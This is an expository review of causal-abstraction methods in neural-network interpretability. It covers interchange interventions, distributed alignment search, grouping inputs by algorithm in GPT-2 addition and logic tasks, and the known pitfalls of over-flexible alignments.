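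Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start with several candidate algorithms and assign each input to those whose predictions hold for it. A regime is then a set of inputs on which the network's internal activity behaves like one particular algorithm. This is the most direct way so far to define a regime by its mechanism, because the groups come from interventions inside the network instead of from similarities among inputs, activations or attributions.

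### Inserting a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One possible algorithm computes x + y and then adds z. An alignment pairs the partial sum x + y with some part of the network's hidden activity.

To test the alignment, we run the network on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3, and a source input, 4 + 5 + 6. An interchange intervention copies the aligned activity from the source run into the base run. If that activity holds x + y, the intervention changes its value from 3 to 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

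Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that turn out as predicted:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{s\to b}=A_{s\to b}\right].$$

Here D is a set of base and source pairs, $N_{s\to b}$ is the network's output on base b after a swap from source s, and $A_{s\to b}$ is the algorithm's output after the same swap. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, defines the algorithm as an abstraction of the network if the two outputs always agree.

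A network may not have separate units for x + y. Suppose one unit holds x + y + z and another holds x + y − z. Later units recover x + y as half the sum of the two, recover z as half their difference, and add the results. The first two units have values (6, 0) on the base input and (15, 3) on the source input. Replacing only the first unit's base value with its source value gives an output of 15, and replacing only the second unit's value leaves the output at 6.

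Distributed alignment search (DAS) solves this by swapping directions instead of units:

$$h'=h_b+RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b).$$

The vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activity, and the k columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. In the example, one direction with equal parts of both units is enough. The difference in activity is (9, 3), its component along that direction is (6, 6), and the base activity becomes (12, 6). The later units recover 9 and 3, and the output is 12. DAS finds R by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed and adjusting the directions until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's.

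### Seven algorithms for one sum

Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly on all 1,000 possible inputs. They considered seven algorithms, each of which stores one intermediate value and then completes the sum. When the value stored for a source input of 4 + 5 + 6 replaces the one stored for 1 + 2 + 3, the algorithms that store x + y, x + z and y + z all predict 12. With 2 + 4 + 7 as the source, each of the seven algorithms predicts a different answer.

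| Stored value | Prediction for 1 + 2 + 3 after a swap from 2 + 4 + 7 |
|---|---|
| x | 7 |
| y | 8 |
| x + y | 9 |
| z | 10 |
| x + z | 11 |
| y + z | 12 |
| x + y + z | 13 |

Without swaps, all seven algorithms give the right answer to every problem. Fidelity therefore can't distinguish between them, however many inputs we test.

For each algorithm and layer, Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to look for the stored value in up to 256 directions of the layer's output, which has 4,608 dimensions across the six tokens of a prompt. They could find x, y and z separately through layer 4, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could find only the complete sum.

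The change between these layers was gradual. The algorithm that stores x + y and the one that stores z did better than the other incomplete ones, but neither was fully accurate. GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so at y it has access to x but not z. This probably explains why x + y did best among the partial sums. The algorithm that stores the complete sum was fully accurate at every layer, but it is trivial because it has no intermediate step to test.

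### Assigning inputs to algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues infer that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore build a combined causal model, which works like a mixture surrogate whose experts are algorithms. For example, it might start with x + y when x is at most 3, start with y + z when x is between 4 and 6, and add everything at once when x is larger. In practice, a greedy search finds the groups:

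1. For each algorithm, test swaps in both directions between every pair of inputs. Link the two inputs with a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Starting with the best-connected inputs, build a group for each algorithm whose average weight stays at or above a chosen accuracy.
3. Keep the largest group, remove its inputs, and repeat with the remaining algorithms.
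4. Assign any leftover inputs to the trivial algorithm.

The share of inputs assigned to nontrivial algorithms measures how much the combined model explains. This share falls as the required accuracy rises. At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required accuracy was between 90 and 100 percent, and the combination of all the algorithms covered the most. At 80 percent, the single algorithms covered as many inputs as the combinations.

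The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". There are 64 of them, because X and Y can each be true or false, the operator can be "and" or "or", and "not" can appear in three places. At layer 10, the algorithm that stores X and the one that stores X after applying its own "not" each explained at most 50 percent of the inputs with perfect accuracy, but together they explained 75 percent. Another pair explained 88 percent together and less than 50 percent each. With 80 percent accuracy, every algorithm explained all the inputs.

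Geiger and colleagues (2021) used a stricter form of this search. They studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each step of a logical algorithm, they tested a million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples and looked for the largest subset of examples in which every swap succeeded. They found sizable subsets for almost every step in a fine-tuned version of the language model BERT that was 88 percent accurate on the task, and much smaller ones in a network that was 46 percent accurate. Pîslar and colleagues consider this criterion too rigid because a single failed swap keeps two inputs out of the same subset.

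### Swaps that succeed without doing anything

Some of the coverage on the logic task requires no real alignment, because a swap that should leave the answer unchanged will succeed even if the swapped activity has no effect on the network.

In half of the 64 expressions, X can't affect the answer because the other side determines it, as in "X or true". Swapping X among these 32 expressions should never change the answer, so an alignment that did nothing would have perfect accuracy on 50 percent of the inputs. Of the other 32, 16 have the same value for X after its own "not", and swapping equal values should change nothing either. Two alignments that do nothing could therefore explain 75 percent of the inputs together, and the reported coverage for these two algorithms is no higher, at most 50 percent separately and 75 percent together. The 88 percent for the other pair is better evidence,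 because two alignments that do nothing would again reach only 75 percent.

Addition is a harder test because a useless alignment would succeed only between inputs with the same stored value, and no value of a single number or partial sum is shared by more than 10 percent of the inputs. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues guarded against useless alignments by requiring at least one swap in each subset to change the answer. Counting only swaps that should change the answer would be a stronger safeguard.

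### One computation at different stages

Even swaps that change the answer can produce groups when the network treats every input alike. Suppose that swapping x + y always transfers 88 percent of the difference between the two partial sums, and that the network rounds its output to a whole number. A difference of 4 causes an error of 0.48, which rounding removes, but a difference of 5 causes an error of 0.6, which is too large for rounding to remove. The greedy search would then return a perfect group containing the inputs with partial sums from 9 to 13, which are 44 percent of the total. The edges of this group come from rounding, much as the edges of the parabola's pieces came from an error tolerance.

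The groups may also reflect when the network performs each step. If, at layer 7, the algorithm that stores x fits some inputs and the one that stores x + y fits others, the network may just have added y sooner for the second group. Pîslar and colleagues describe the algorithms as different points in a computational process. Similarly, Pythia models settled on rare words in later layers than common words, although interchange interventions in a late layer worked equally well across word frequencies.

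Following the same inputs through several layers would help distinguish these possibilities. If the first group switches to x + y at layer 8, the network probably runs one algorithm on both groups at different speeds. If the network computes x + y first for one group and y + z first for the other, it adds the numbers in different orders, which would be a real difference in mechanism. The published groupings cover only one layer for each task.

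A network can also store x and x + y at the same time in different directions. The search assigns each input to one algorithm even if several fit it, so an algorithm may also fit inputs outside its group.

### Groups on new inputs

Pîslar and colleagues measure a group's accuracy on the same swaps that they used to choose its members, which favors inputs that did well by chance. DAS also trained on swaps between the same kinds of inputs, with 256,000 training examples for addition and 4,096 for logic, which is the number of ordered pairs that 64 expressions can form. A fairer test would choose the groups on some inputs, learn a rule for membership, and measure accuracy on other inputs.

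Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, make some progress toward this by training a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens. They began with an algorithm that stored only the final answer. Using DAS, they found a location in layer 7 where swapping this answer succeeded 78 percent of the time.

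Grouping inputs by which swaps succeeded separated those where "A and B" was true from those where it was false. Swaps usually worked within each group but not between groups. Classifiers could predict a new input's group from either the truth values of A, B and C or features of the network's activations, and the two sets of predictions largely agreed.

These groups pass a test that Pîslar and colleagues did not report, but they need not have separate mechanisms, because the network could produce both groups by applying the same formula to every input. The location may hold C, in which case swaps would succeed 81 percent of the time, close to the observed figure. When "A and B" is false, the final answer is the same as C, so swapping C works. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always true, so swaps within that group succeed whatever they change.

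The division also suggested that the algorithm was missing "A and B" as an intermediate value. When Li and colleagues added it, DAS found it almost perfectly at another location, and repeating the procedure revealed A as a further step.

This partly addresses a limit of the approach, which can only choose among the algorithms researchers supply. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that researchers typically have to specify the whole algorithm before testing it. If the addition network relied on many overlapping rules of thumb, like those Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama, none of the seven candidates would describe it, though some might still fit enough inputs to form a group.

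### When the alignment does the work

DAS restricts an alignment to directions, which assumes that the network stores values linearly. If it doesn't, a more flexible alignment may be needed. However, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if alignments are unrestricted, every algorithm for a task can fit every network that solves it. The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different activity, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's values in the right order. It also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text.

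The addition task shows roughly why this is possible. A flexible alignment can relabel the activity for 1 + 2 + 3 as "partial sum 3, remaining number 3", even if the network never computes a partial sum. Swapping in the partial sum from 4 + 5 + 6 changes the label to "partial sum 9, remaining number 3". The alignment then has to translate this label back into some activity that makes the network output 12, such as its activity for 5 + 4 + 3. Every swap succeeds, but only because the alignment contains the information needed to get the right answer.

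Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. They used invertible neural networks as alignments and tested them on the recipient-naming task, with an algorithm that stored the order in which the two names appeared. The algorithm reached perfect IIA on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Results from alignments that only rotated the activity matched the models' abilities more closely, improving as a 410-million-parameter model learned the task.

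Flexible alignments sometimes fit poorly. On a task that compares two pairs of objects, an algorithm that stored the first object stayed near 50 percent IIA, possibly because the alignment network was too small. On the name task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that loose definitions of implementing a computation are trivial. In their view, a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense under a very complicated alignment, because researchers can still use the alignment to control the network's output. But a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations, and an alignment unrelated to how the network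 works is unlikely to do that.

Sutter and colleagues also emphasize generalization, so the two sides largely agree. Their results suggest that the test inputs need to differ substantially from the training inputs, since the flexible alignments worked on unseen sentences with familiar names. For the addition network, that could mean leaving every problem containing a 7 out of training and testing on those, which would be harder to pass than a test on a random split of the 1,000 sums.

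Restricting alignments to directions does not remove the problem entirely. In the two-unit example, suppose the later units copied the first unit, x + y + z, to the output. Every swap along the shared direction would still give the predicted answer. DAS would therefore identify a stored partial sum with perfect accuracy, even though the network had already computed the full sum and the second unit had no effect on the output.

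Makelov and colleagues called a closely related effect an interpretability illusion. Wu and colleagues replied that a real representation can also overlap with directions that later layers ignore. Both can be right, because the two versions of the example respond identically to these swaps. To tell the versions apart, we have to look at the later units, which hold x + y separately in only one version.

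*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports such misleading alignments in language models. The method used a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions, which is only slightly more flexible than standard DAS. It could make Pythia-1B appear to follow a nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. The alignment combined a direction that separates subjects by gender with an unrelated direction that changes the verb.

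The same thing happened with a more plausible algorithm. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answers 27 + 64 with 91, which requires carrying a one. Replacing that carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81, and the slightly more flexible alignment could reliably produce such changes. But removing the two dimensions that alignment used lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.1 percent on average. The model therefore seems to add without those two dimensions, although Sutter and colleagues caution that other parts may have compensated.

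Pîslar and colleagues used standard DAS, so the 2025 theorem does not apply to their alignments. But their logic task still leaves the alignments a lot of freedom, because a layer's activity has 11,520 dimensions and there are only 64 inputs. If the 64 sets of activations are linearly independent, some direction exists for any two-way split of the inputs, which is half of what a parasitic alignment needs. Removing the directions aligned with one algorithm would help check the groups. If a group depends on that algorithm's stored value, the network should then make more mistakes on that group than on the others.
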